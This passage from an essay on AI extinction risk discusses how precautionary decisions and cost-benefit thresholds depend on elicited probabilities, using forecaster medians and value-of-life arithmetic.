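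This objection to using single probabilities is strong for wars and pandemics but weak for extinction. Extinction kills everyone, so if we count only people alive today, the size of the loss is fixed, and the expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by 8 billion. Taleb and colleagues would also have decision-makers study the shape of the whole distribution, but there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to learn it.

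A better answer for Taleb's side is that sorting serious dangers from fanciful ones takes only a coarse judgement. The professionals in Slovic and Monahan's study made nearly the same decisions about patients under both scales, although the probabilities they gave were half as high on one scale as on the other. A regulator might likewise know that AI deserves precautions without having even a tacit probability in mind.

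But precautionary rules tend to need something more exact than this. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses a rule that would protect any AI system with a significant probability of being sentient. Someone has to decide what counts as significant, and we can't be confident in applying the rule if we can't tell whether a system meets that threshold. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) finds a similar need even for dangers that nobody has thought of. In its model, the decision-maker gives these unforeseen possibilities a weight that reflects how seriously she takes them. Suppose the risky option is better by 10 units in the foreseen outcomes, which have full weight, and worse by 1,000 in the unforeseen ones. She should then choose the safe option if the weight on the unforeseen outcomes is above 0.01. This weight isn't a probability,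 but she still has to come up with it, and a survey that asked her for it could presumably change it too.

Many decisions depend only on whether a probability is above some threshold. Fay usually pays $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, which implies $10 million per life. At that rate, halving the risk of extinction is worth about $1.3 billion if the risk is 1 in 30 million, and $800 trillion, several times the world's annual output, if the risk is 2%. A government that can't choose between these probabilities, or thinks in terms of a range that includes both, can still accept a measure that halves the risk for $1 billion. If the measure costs $1 trillion, it must save at least 100,000 expected lives to be worthwhile, so the risk must be at least 1 in 40,000.

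The XPT medians for extinction from AI, 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts, are both far above that threshold. The measure is worth its cost on either figure, so the government doesn't need to decide which group is right. But if superforecasters' answers fell by a factor of even a few hundred when they were asked for "1 in X", far less than the public's answers fell, their median would drop below the threshold and the two groups' numbers could support opposite decisions.
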